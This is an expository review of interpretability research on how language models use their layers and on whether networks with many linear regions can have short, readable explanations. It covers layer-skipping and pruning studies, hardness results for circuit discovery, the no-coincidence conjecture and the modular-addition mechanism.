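Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped one layer at a time in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B while it processed ten school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. They measured the largest change that each skip caused in every later layer's contribution. These changes were large when the skipped layer was in the first half of the model and small when it was in the second half. Yet the late layers mattered just as much for the model's predictions, so they contribute usefully but largely independently of each other.

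In another version, they skipped a layer only for the tokens up to a chosen position and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top. The second half therefore does not seem to compute intermediate results for later tokens to use.

Csordás and colleagues also applied the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer into next-token probabilities, skipping the remaining layers. From about the middle of the network, these predictions moved quickly towards the final one. The researchers concluded that the second half of the network mainly refines the current prediction.

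Other researchers have removed layers permanently. Andrey Gromov and colleagues deleted half of a model's layers with little effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but the model got worse at mathematics. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that removing even one layer at certain depths severely damaged performance on GSM8K and on a programming test, while summarisation mostly survived. The pruned models also failed at simple sums, even in a test that required no written working. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found that the layers whose removal hurt performance were spread across more of Llama 3.1 8B for mathematics questions than for commonsense questions.

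Multiple-choice tests of knowledge therefore exaggerate how many layers a model can do without. Even if a model performs just as well after a layer is removed, that cannot show that the layer does nothing. If two layers do the same job, the model may still perform well after losing either one, but not both.

### Harder questions and larger models

If models solved problems by composing partial results, they should rely more on later layers for harder problems. For 20 examples at each difficulty level, Csordás and colleagues calculated the average layer number, weighting each layer by its effect on later computation. The average did not rise with the difficulty of competition mathematics problems or with the number of facts the model had to chain together to answer a question.

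They also trained linear maps to predict the residual streams of the 48-layer Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the 28-layer Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so layer 14 of the small model corresponds roughly to layer 24 of the large one. This suggests that the larger model spreads similar computation over more layers. But both models start from the same tokens and end by predicting the next token, which would produce some of this alignment anyway. A map with a low overall error can also miss a small but important part of the stream.

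Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, looked for the layer at which Qwen 2.5 models switch from computing to refining. They used three criteria: the updates start to reinforce the residual stream instead of partly cancelling it, the distance between the logit lens prediction and the final prediction falls to half its maximum, or the lens's five most likely tokens overlap the final five by more than 30 per cent. The table gives that layer's position on GSM8K as a share of the network's depth.

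| Model | Layers | Updates reinforce the stream | Halfway to the final prediction | Likeliest tokens overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B Instruct | 28 | 75% | 82% | 86% |
| 7B Instruct | 28 | 75% | 93% | 96% |
| 14B Instruct | 48 | 69% | 88% | 96% |
| 32B Instruct | 64 | 73% | 92% | 95% |

By the reinforcement criterion, the share of layers after the switch is about the same at every model size, so larger models have more of these layers. But the share depends on the criterion. In the 32B model, one criterion classes 27 per cent of the layers as refinement and another classes 5 per cent. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their logit-lens measures are unstable. For one small model, the halfway point was layer 1 on GSM8K but layers 20 and 24 on two other tests. They found no consistent increase in depth from commonsense questions to contest mathematics.

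These averages over many tokens may hide differences between problems. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) therefore tested models on short family stories with one-word answers. In one story, Michael might have a son, John, who has a sister, Elizabeth, and the model must give Elizabeth's relation to Michael. Each story chained two to ten relations, and the model had to answer without writing out intermediate steps.

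In several of the larger models, including Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, correct answers to short stories appeared several layers earlier than those to long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference. Curth and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories. When they adjusted all the weights, answers to longer stories appeared in later layers, especially in the larger models. These models did worse on stories with 11 to 15 relations, perhaps because they had no spare layers. Models fine-tuned with only limited changes to their attention weights handled the longer stories but showed no such delay.

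Pretrained models thus seem able to use more of their depth than they usually do. Csordás and colleagues saw the same in small transformers trained from scratch on mathematics, which used more layers for later steps of a calculation. These models used more of their layers for the answer when they did not also have to learn to predict the question's wording.

### Averaging instead of composing

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, studied what the middle layers do by measuring the angle by which each layer rotates the residual stream. In Pythia-410M, the middle layers rotated it by similar, small angles for 99.6 per cent of tokens. In deeper Pythia models, each layer rotated it less, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. The updates from successive layers pointed in largely unrelated directions.

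Liu and colleagues suggest that most layers act like repeated estimates of the same quantity, each with its own error. If the errors are independent and equal in size, averaging ℓ such estimates divides the mean squared error by ℓ. Near the best prediction, the training loss grows with the squared error, so the part of the loss due to limited depth should fall as 1/ℓ. In a fit to about 200 models from the Chinchilla project, a study of how loss depends on model size, this part fell as ℓ to the power −1.2 ± 0.3. Doubling the depth would roughly halve it. Some theories of composition predict a much faster, exponential fall.

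The loss curve does not prove that layers average. In experiments with small artificial networks, layers that approximated a smooth, continuous process also gave a 1/ℓ law early in training. That explanation is less likely for Pythia, because its successive updates point in unrelated directions. But the loss is an average over all tokens, so a few tokens that require real composition would hardly affect it.

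### How close the layers are to linear

A stack of linear layers is equivalent to a single linear layer, so depth would add nothing to a model whose layers were all linear. In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) fitted the best linear map from the residual stream at each layer to the residual stream at the next in several families of language models. The maps explained close to 99% of the variation.

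The running sum accounts for much of this linearity. Suppose that each layer adds a vector one tenth as long as the stream, in an unrelated direction that no linear map can predict. A linear map then leaves 0.01/1.01 of the new stream unexplained, so the score is 0.99 even though the layer's own contribution is entirely non-linear. After 80 such layers, a linear map from the initial stream to the final one would leave 55 per cent unexplained. When Razzhigaev and colleagues scored only the layers' contributions, linearity dropped significantly. The linearity of the whole stream also fell during pretraining.

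Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, replaced MLPs one at a time with their best linear approximations and measured how much perplexity rose. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty, and a perplexity of 20 corresponds to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. In GPT-2 Large, no replacement raised perplexity by more than 3.7 per cent. In Pythia-2.8B, the smallest increase was 1.9 per cent, but replacing the first layer's MLP raised perplexity by 513 per cent.

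The need for a non-linear MLP depended on context rather than on the token. Tokens that needed one in one set of Wikipedia articles did not reliably need one in another (the correlation was 0.04). GPT-2 Medium improved by 10.2 per cent after further training with four of its MLPs made linear, and Balogh takes this as evidence that some MLPs were harmful. The result does not support that conclusion, because ordinary further training improved the model by 14.8 per cent. A version that could switch between linear and non-linear MLPs improved by 17.3 per cent.

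Attention remains non-linear when MLPs are replaced with linear maps. Also, if replacing the MLP in one layer does little harm, that does not show that a model could do without all its non-linear MLPs at once. Older evidence from BERT, a transformer that reads text in both directions, suggests that linear maps miss much of what MLPs do. In *How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022), they left 30 to 60 per cent of the variance in the MLPs' contribution unexplained.

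*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a linear map computed for a single input reproduced the output of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models on that input with a relative error of about one millionth. The method freezes certain non-linear factors at the values they take for that input, which makes the rest of the computation linear.

The same can be done with x² by writing it as x times x and freezing one factor. At x = 3, this gives the linear map 3x, which correctly returns 9. At x = 4, the same map returns 12 instead of 16. Its slope is 3, while the slope of x² at x = 3 is 6. A ReLU network's affine function holds throughout a region, but a frozen map is guaranteed to match the model only at the input that produced it. The frozen map therefore does not show how many different maps the model uses across inputs.

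### Problems that need more layers as inputs grow

Some problems provably benefit from a little extra depth. Suppose a model must work out the order of five objects after 1,024 shuffles. Following the shuffles one by one takes 1,024 steps. Repeatedly combining neighbouring pairs leaves 512 shuffles, then 256, and so on, until one remains after ten rounds.

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) uses this idea to prove that transformers can recognise every regular language, meaning any set of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise. For strings of up to n symbols, 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough, where the brackets mean rounding up. So 32 layers can handle 64 symbols, and 80 layers can handle about 262,000. The paper gives higher limits of 107 and 440,000, which appear to leave out the rounding.

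A transformer with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width cannot recognize every regular language at every input length, unless threshold circuits of fixed depth are more powerful than most theorists believe. The same limit applies to deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph. One construction solves this path problem for n points with 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers, so 32 layers are enough for 128 points. But it also needs n³ blank tokens as working space, or about 2.1 million for 128 points.

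To test whether training finds such solutions, Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences of shuffles of five objects. Doubling the number of shuffles a network could handle with 95 per cent accuracy took about 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in the construction. By their fitted line, 6 layers handle about 23 shuffles and 24 layers about 310. Adding width helped far less. Extrapolation from widths of 128 to 1,024 suggests that a six-layer network would need a width of several hundred trillion to handle 310 shuffles.

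Gradient descent can therefore learn to use depth in the way the theory predicts. The training data may have made this easier, because they gave the correct order after every shuffle, not only the last. As in the learnable hierarchies of the previous section, the network received a training signal from short sequences before it could handle long ones.

Earlier work had shown that transformers often need far fewer layers than a problem has steps. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proved this for finite automata, machines that update a state after each symbol. A transformer can simulate T steps of any finite automaton with a number of layers proportional to log T, and for many automata the number need not grow with T. In experiments with 19 automata and sequences of 100 symbols, the best of 20 training runs on each task reached over 99 per cent accuracy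 with at most 16 layers.

These shortcuts were fragile. On parity, accuracy fell when sequences were longer than in training or had a different share of 1s. The networks seem to have counted the 1s and then classified the total as odd or even, which fails for totals that were rare or absent in training.

### Dependent steps and distinct behaviours

The number of dependent steps in a computation does not determine how complicated the resulting function is. A single transformer layer can compute parity by counting the ones, even though flipping any bit changes the answer. Conversely, 80 layers that each rotate the residual stream by one degree perform 80 dependent steps, but together they compute one linear map, a rotation by 80 degrees.

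A model whose layers compose little may still have many distinct behaviours. A single ReLU layer with 784 inputs can have an astronomical number of linear regions, and the MLPs in GPT-2 Medium have 1,024 inputs, though they are smooth rather than piecewise linear.

The effective-depth results affect the claim that complexity grows exponentially with depth, because when layers act side by side, another layer adds pieces much as extra width would, instead of multiplying the pieces that earlier layers made. Farid's measurements of two small Pythia models are consistent with this, since stretching by successive layers mostly failed to build up. But the layers in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B influence each other, and nobody has measured how many distinct behaviours this produces.

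### Repeating layers

Looped transformers apply the same block of layers several times, which adds dependent steps without adding weights. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory, cites evidence that many reasoning problems need more depth rather than more parameters. It also describes a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters that competes with ordinary models that have tens of billions. *Looped World Models* (2026) summarises work in which running more loops after training improved results predictably.

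*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, however, cites a finding that repeating layers more worsens performance at equal computational depth when model size and the amount of data are chosen optimally. It adds that no remedy for weak deep layers has been shown to make loss fall faster with scale. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes looped models designed to compete with ordinary ones at equal pretraining compute, and reports that they match leading models on reasoning. These models also used a new post-training method, so the loops may not explain all of the gain.

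### Written reasoning as added depth

Language models can also reuse their layers by writing, because each token they write becomes an input to the first layer on the next pass. A single pass through 80 layers allows at most 80 layers of dependent computation, but writing 1,000 tokens allows up to 80,000. A limit on what one pass can compute therefore does not apply when the model writes out its reasoning.

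Attention lets a layer use earlier tokens' streams only at the same depth, so only the written token carries a result from the top of the network back to the bottom. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 17 bits. Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that a fixed-depth transformer that writes a number of steps proportional to log n can still compute only what fixed-depth threshold circuits can, whereas repeating its layers that many times probably lets it compute more.

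Writing out more steps can make up for this. In the automaton experiments, Liu and colleagues trained transformers to output each intermediate state and to attend more to recent tokens. These models computed parity perfectly on sequences longer than any in training, where the shortcut solutions had failed.

Models trained to write long chains of reasoning seem to gain from the extra tokens rather than from using more of their layers for each token. Hu and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 models with versions trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and found no increase in effective depth. In the 32B version, layer updates began to reinforce the residual stream at layers 42 to 46, compared with layers 43 to 46 in the original.

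The length of the written reasoning overstates how many steps a model needs, however. Zhai (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, cut correct chains of reasoning short and forced the model to answer. Across four reasoning models and two mathematics benchmarks, an average of between 61 and 93 per cent of the steps could be removed without changing the correct answer. In six of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the median problem needed only the first step. Even on the hardest problems of one benchmark, the models could do without 46 to 85 per cent of the steps. The discarded steps may have served as checks, or the model may have been able to do the same work within its layers. This test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

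## Whether a huge number of pieces rules out a short explanation

By most measurements, trained networks are far below the exponential maximum. Even if a network reached it and behaved differently in each of exponentially many regions, whether anyone could explain the network would depend on how the regions relate to one another.

### The enumeration argument

A ReLU network is easy to explain within a single linear region. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves that the inputs that produce a given activation pattern form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape without dents. If the network has N hidden units, 2N linear inequalities describe the polytope. Inside it, one affine function gives the exact influence of each input variable on the output.

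The difficulty is that the number of polytopes can reach 2ᴺ. A sawtooth network with 40 folds has only 80 units, but reading a list of its linear pieces at one per second would take about 35,000 years. Any shorter summary has to treat some pieces alike, and if those pieces behave differently, it will be wrong about some of them. An explanation short enough to read would therefore be incomplete.

This argument holds if the regions are unrelated. An independent yes-or-no choice in each of R regions gives 2ᴿ possible functions. Descriptions of K bits can distinguish at most 2ᴷ of them, so most need a description of about R bits.

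A network's weights and biases describe its function completely, so the function cannot involve more independent choices than they have bits. A network with two inputs, three hidden layers of 32 units and one output has 2,241 weights and biases, or 71,712 bits at 32 bits each. Folding can give it 34,668,544 regions. Each region's affine function takes three numbers, so the full list has about 104 million numbers, over 46,000 times the number of weights and biases. Since the weights and biases determine the whole list, the regions must be closely related.

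A list of regions is then a very wasteful way to describe the network. A table of weights is shorter, but it is not an explanation either. An explanation has to be much shorter than the weights, or divide them into parts that people can understand.

### Three functions with many pieces

| | Tent map, folded 20 times | Parity of 20 bits | Random chaotic network, 20 layers of 1,000 tanh units |
|---|---|---|---|
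| Complexity | about a million linear pieces | about a million input combinations, and every bit matters | no linear pieces, but turning that grows exponentially with depth |
| Shortest known exact description | one fold, repeated 20 times | whether the number of 1s is odd | about 20 million weights |
| Repeated part | the fold | a step that takes in one more bit | none |

The iterated tent map folds the interval from 0 to 1 in half, stretches it back to full length, and repeats this 20 times. Each layer of the network does one fold and stretch. This description also leads to a shortcut for computing the output for a particular input. If x is written in binary, n folds remove the first n digits after the point and, if the last digit removed was a 1, swap the 0s and 1s in the rest. For example, 9/16 is 0.1001 in binary, and three folds turn it into 0.1, or ½. If every layer's tent had a different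 height, the explanation would need 20 extra numbers, which is still far fewer than the function's roughly one million pieces.

Parts can also repeat side by side. Stargalla and colleagues construct a function that applies the same four-unit zigzag to each of its n inputs, adds the results and a small constant δ, and passes the sum through one more ReLU. With 20 inputs, these 81 units produce 1 + 2⁴⁰ regions, or about 1.1 trillion, counting connected open regions. The function equals δ minus the distance to the nearest corner of a cube, measured along the axes, or zero where that is negative. The cube has 2²⁰ corners, and the bump at each corner has 2²⁰ linear pieces.

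The parity of 20 bits can be described completely in one line, as whether the number of 1s is odd or even, even though someone who ignores just one of the bits can predict it no better than by guessing.

No such account is known for the random network. Its weights are drawn independently, so no layer repeats another, and understanding one layer does not help with the next. Different weights can give the same function, because reordering the units in a layer, or reversing the signs of a tanh unit's incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the function. But using this to shorten the description saves fewer than 10,000 of the 16 million bits needed to list a layer's weights at 16 bits each. Nobody has proved that a much shorter description is impossible.

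Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, show how little such a network's outputs can have in common. Like Poole and colleagues, they follow the correlation c between the signals for two inputs. With weights that keep the signals at a constant size, the next layer of a very wide network has

c′ = p₀ + p₁c + p₂c² + p₃c³ + …

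where the coefficients are never negative and add up to 1. The coefficient p₀ is zero exactly when the activation function averages to zero over a bell curve. In that case, and if the function is non-linear, the correlation shrinks towards zero with depth for any two inputs that are not multiples of each other. Otherwise it settles above zero.

Tanh meets this condition, but ReLU does not unless 1/√(2π), about 0.4, is subtracted from its output. For this shifted ReLU, p₁ is about 0.73, so 20 layers reduce a correlation of 0.1 to about 0.0002. The outputs for any fixed set of inputs then look almost like independent random numbers. The proof requires a width that grows exponentially with depth and leaves out some small corrections for finite width.

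A shifted-ReLU network is an ordinary ReLU network in which each bias after the first layer equals −0.4 times the sum of the unit's incoming weights. Hanin and Rolnick's bounds on region counts do not apply when the weights determine the biases in this way, so the bounds do not conflict with the shifted-ReLU result.

The explainable functions differ from the random network in that they reuse a few parts, not in their number of pieces. Having few pieces does not guarantee a short explanation either. A linear classifier for CIFAR-10 has only one piece but 30,720 weights, and if those weights follow no pattern, it has no short explanation.

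### When a short description does not explain

Reuse has to take a form that people can follow. Michael Winer gives an example in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an overview of the Alignment Research Center's search for mathematical explanations of neural networks. AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself. It has a very short description, because the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed are in principle enough to reproduce its weights exactly. But someone using that description to find out how AlphaZero chooses a move would have to rerun the training, and would end up with the same unexplained weights. Winer suggests combining several descriptions, each longer than the last but faster to run.

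Winer also distinguishes description length from sophistication, which is roughly the length of the part of a description that captures structure rather than chance. A random string has no short description, but its sophistication is low because "it's random" covers everything important about it. A random network is simple in the same sense. Its average behaviour may have a short explanation even though its individual outputs do not.

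The Alignment Research Center has developed a method for estimating the average output of such networks from their weights, without running them on sample inputs. It starts with the known input distribution and calculates summary statistics, such as means and variances, layer by layer. On average over random weights, it needs less computation than sampling to reach a given accuracy.

### Regions as the unit of explanation

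*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) tries to build explanations out of the regions, or polytopes, as an alternative to using single units or directions. Single units often respond to several unrelated things. Directions, which are weighted combinations of units, can change their meaning as the signal along them grows, because later units switch on or off. No units switch within a polytope, so directions keep their meaning there.

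Black and colleagues group similar polytopes to avoid listing every one. Each polytope has a code, its activation pattern over a chosen range of layers. The codes of neighbouring polytopes differ in one unit, so these polytopes transform their inputs in similar ways unless some weights are unusually large. Black and colleagues propose that a feature, something the network represents, is a group of nearby polytopes with similar transformations. They tested three predictions on the image classifier InceptionV1 and on GPT-2 Small.

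One prediction is that such groups should have a single meaning even where units do not. The researchers used a standard algorithm to cluster activations and, separately, the on-off codes. Most of the activation clusters had a clear theme, such as one kind of animal or strings of DNA. Clustering the codes also put similar examples together, such as "http" and "https". But most of the 64 directions they extracted from a layer of GPT-2 Small by a standard method also had a single meaning, so the polytopes were not needed to find meaningful parts in that layer.

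They also expected more boundaries between images of different classes than between images of the same class. They measured the density of boundaries by dividing the number of units that differed between two codes by the distance between the activations. In the trained InceptionV1, the density was higher between classes, and the gap grew in later layers. An untrained network did not show this pattern. The difference was small, though statistically clear, so boundaries partly reflect meaning, but most have some other role.

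Multiplying the activations for an image by a growing factor eventually changes the classifier's answer, for example from cougar to cheetah. Black and colleagues' remaining prediction was that these changes would happen where boundaries are dense. Instead, boundaries were densest when the activations were scaled down, and many changes of class occurred at large factors, where boundaries were sparse.

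Grouping the pieces reduces the enumeration problem but does not eliminate it. Suppose a layer represents 30 features, each independently present or absent. A list of the features has 30 entries, but a clustering method that puts each input in exactly one group may need over a billion groups, one for every combination. Black and colleagues recognised that clusters allow only one feature at a time, and suggested looking for codes that can be combined. They were "not sure" that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, and had not found a way to turn polytopes into a decomposition. It was also unclear how to extend the idea to attention.

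Most later work on language models kept directions as the basic unit and looked for large sets of them, with only a few active at once. Lee Sharkey and Dan Braun, who co-wrote the paper, later developed methods that split up a network's weights instead. Those methods look for parts that are reused across many inputs.

### How hard the search can be

Even if a short explanation exists, finding or checking it may take too long. Counting regions exactly is infeasible even with one hidden layer, although one can efficiently tell whether such a network has more than one region. Stargalla and colleagues proved that with two hidden layers even this is NP-complete, so an efficient method for it would yield efficient methods for thousands of other problems that theorists believe have none. The result covers the four definitions of a region that depend only on the network's function, while the problem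 is trivial for the two based on activation patterns.

The proof turns a logical formula with n yes-or-no variables into a network. Each corner of an n-dimensional cube represents one way of setting the variables. The network outputs zero everywhere except for a small bump at each corner that makes the formula true. If no corner does, the network is zero everywhere and has one region. Finding out whether it has a second region therefore requires finding out whether any setting makes the formula true. With 50 variables, the only bump could be at any one of about 10¹⁵ corners.

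For three or more hidden layers and the same four definitions, it is also NP-hard to estimate the number of regions to within a factor of 2ⁿ, or about a million with 20 inputs. Under the same kind of assumption, Stargalla and colleagues also proved that no efficient method can always tell whether two networks with two hidden layers compute the same function. This limits how well anyone can check an explanation that takes the form of a simpler network.

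*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies the search for circuits, small sets of units that carry out a task. A circuit is sufficient if it still gives the network's answer after every other unit is removed. The results concern MLPs, including those inside transformers.

| Problem | For given inputs | For all possible inputs |
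|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit of at most a given size | NP-complete | complete for a class believed to be harder than NP |
| Find the smallest sufficient circuit approximately | no efficient method under any of five notions of approximation | the same |
| Find a sufficient circuit with one unit known to be essential | efficient | open |

The problem is harder when the circuit must work for all inputs, because even checking one proposed circuit means searching the inputs for a counterexample. Limiting the network to a few layers does not remove the difficulty. If the circuit can be any size, it is not yet known whether an efficient method can find one from which nothing more can be removed.

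The efficient case is finding what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit. The search starts with the whole network, which gives the right answer, and removes units one at a time until the answer changes. The circuit just before the change is sufficient, and the unit whose removal caused the change is essential to it. This takes at most 1,000 tests for a network with 1,000 units, even though the network has about 10³⁰¹ possible circuits. But the circuit may contain many unnecessary units and may fail on other inputs.

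Practical methods make similar compromises. A widely used algorithm by Arthur Conmy and colleagues goes through components one at a time and removes each one whose removal has little effect. CircuitLasso, from *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), infers a graph of connections between units, using computation that grows roughly with the square of the number of locations examined. Neither method is guaranteed to find the smallest circuit.

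### Worst cases and trained networks

A hardness theorem shows that every efficient method fails on some networks. The networks used in the proofs encode logical puzzles, and there is no evidence that ordinary training produces them. Such a theorem also doesn't show that typical cases are hard. Deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied is NP-complete, but general-purpose solvers handle many large formulas that arise in practice. Adolfi and colleagues suggest using these solvers to find circuits for given inputs.

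They also accept that trained networks could have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but they think the evidence so far is against it. Existing methods often find circuits that do not reproduce the network's behaviour, and different methods give conflicting results. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the methods may be poor, or single units may be the wrong parts to look for, as Sharkey and colleagues argued in their review of open problems. The theorems cover only circuits made of units, so they do not show that other decompositions are equally hard to find.

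The theorems also limit the search for an explanation, not its existence, so a network can be decomposable in principle even if every practical attempt to decompose it fails. A small number of regions does not guarantee an easy search either, since the networks with hidden bumps can have very few regions.

Worst cases matter more if someone deliberately hides a behaviour. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no one can learn anything useful from its code beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled in this way, analysing them would be hopeless. Winer therefore wants to record structure as it appears during training, before anything can obscure it.

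### The no-coincidence conjecture

A network that does something far too unusual to be chance falls between the worst case and the random network, and it is the case that matters most. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that when an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 3s made up 11 per cent of the digits of π instead of 10 per cent, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a precise conjecture.

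The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which turn 3n bits into 3n bits and never send two inputs to the same output. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each of these inputs would have a chance of about 1 in 1,024 of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. On average, about 1,024 of them would do so, and the chance that none would is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

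Some circuits have this property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns ten final zeros into ten final ones. The conjecture states that every circuit with the property has it for some reason, and that a single efficient program can recognise all such circuits. The program receives a circuit and an advice string whose length is at most polynomial in the size of the circuit. It must accept every circuit with the property when given some suitable advice, and must reject 99 per cent of random circuits whatever the advice.

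The advice does not have to be a proof. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest. This fact raises the chance of the coincidence from 10⁻⁴⁴⁵ to about 37 per cent, so the checker must accept it as a reason, even though many such circuits lack the property. If the checker could never accept a circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most theorists think is false. Allowing some mistakes makes the conjecture much weaker. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* argues that, under one plausible extra assumption, a weak version would imply much stronger ones.

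For a trained network, the coincidence is that it performs far better on its training data than a network with random weights would. The Alignment Research Center believes this too must have a reason in the network's structure, and says a disproof of the conjecture might change its research direction. Dunbar and Aaronson think a disproof would suggest that inscrutable circuits are common and that some probably exist inside AI models.

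One proposed test of the idea uses random networks with tanh or shifted-ReLU units. The coincidence would be that no input in a large set makes all the outputs negative. With ten nearly independent outputs, all ten should be negative for about one input in 1,024, so finding no such input among a million would need explaining. In a plain ReLU network, the outputs for different inputs are correlated, so finding none would be less surprising.

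The conjecture is unproved, and there is little evidence from worked examples. Winer reports that the organisation does not yet fully understand any non-trivial case in which correcting an estimate requires identifying and using a network's structure.

Even if the conjecture is true, it would not guarantee a decomposition that people can read. It states that suitable advice exists but gives no method for finding it. The advice can be as long as the circuit's description or longer, and only the checking program has to be able to use it. The Alignment Research Center does not aim for explanations that humans can understand, because it does not think it is safe to assume that people will be able to understand the structures that matter for safety.

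## Whether simple behaviour guarantees a mechanism people can read

Even if training usually produces functions that vary slowly and have short descriptions on typical data, people may not be able to read the networks that compute them. One reason to expect that they can is that a network that learned a function with a short description presumably computes it in some economical way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend a related claim, the Explanatory View Hypothesis, that neural networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand.

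Smoothness would also make single decisions easier to explain. If a function's slope changes by at most M per unit of distance, a linear approximation made at one input is wrong by at most ½Mr² at distance r. With M = 0.1, the error is at most 0.05 one unit away but can reach 5 ten units away. A linear explanation of the network's decision about one image would then also hold for similar images. But the bound applies only if M limits the change in slope in every direction, and most of the measurements are averages over random directions or typical inputs. A local linear explanation also describes only how the output responds to the input, not the steps the network takes to compute it.

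### Different weights, same behaviour

A network can compute a very simple function with weights that look like noise. Take a network that copies 1,000 numbers from input to output. Its first layer forms 1,000 random mixtures of the inputs, and for each mixture r, one unit computes max(0, r) and another computes max(0, −r). The first minus the second is r, so the output layer can undo the mixing and return the original numbers exactly. Each of the 2,000 units responds to all the inputs, and the four million weights show no obvious pattern. A different random mixing gives a different network with identical outputs. Someone who noticed that one matrix undoes the other could explain the network in a sentence, but they could not learn this from the outputs alone.

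Many explanations can also fit the same trained network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute exclusive or (XOR), which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They listed every circuit in the network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit's units could be interpreted as logic gates in 536 ways consistent with their activity. The network therefore has more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another. When they widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000.

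XOR has only four possible inputs, so it constrains very loosely how each unit can be interpreted. A richer task might leave fewer candidate explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. But in a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone still contained 3,209 valid circuits. A circuit that works alone is also not necessarily the one the full network relies on.

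In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) looked for the same problem in language models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. The questions had two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then from Simba to the villain, Scar. Yavuz chose 12 neurons for each question and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, such as "Simba". Replacing random neurons never had this effect.

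Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, either of two subsets that shared no neurons was enough to change the answer. This was more common when the model had been unsure, though Yavuz chose the cut-off for confidence after seeing some of the results.

In another experiment, a group of 12 neurons looked important because setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct capital city by 27 per cent. But the neurons carried no detectable information about the question. Replacing their values with those from a question about a different city changed almost nothing, because the values were nearly the same for every question.

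*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that evidence about circuits does not hold when analysts make different but defensible choices, and that the resulting circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

### Addition on a circle

The best-known success in explaining a whole network concerns a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained the network on 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and it learned to add the rest almost perfectly.

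According to their account, the network places each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding b turns the point further round the circle, and going past 112 brings it back to the start, just as the remainder does. The network then gives each possible answer c a score of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

which is 1 when c is correct and lower otherwise.

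One frequency does not separate the answers well. At k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from five frequencies, because only the right answer scores high at all five. With equal weights, the totals are as follows.

| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| wrong by 8 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.395 |
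| wrong by 16 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.340 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.590 |

No other wrong answer scores higher than the one that is wrong by 16, so the correct answer wins by a wide margin.

A weighted sum of these five waves explained 95 per cent of the variance in the network's 1.4 million output scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the network perform much worse, while removing everything else from the output scores reduced its loss by 70 per cent. A description of the mechanism is far shorter than the table or the list of the network's roughly 226,000 weights.

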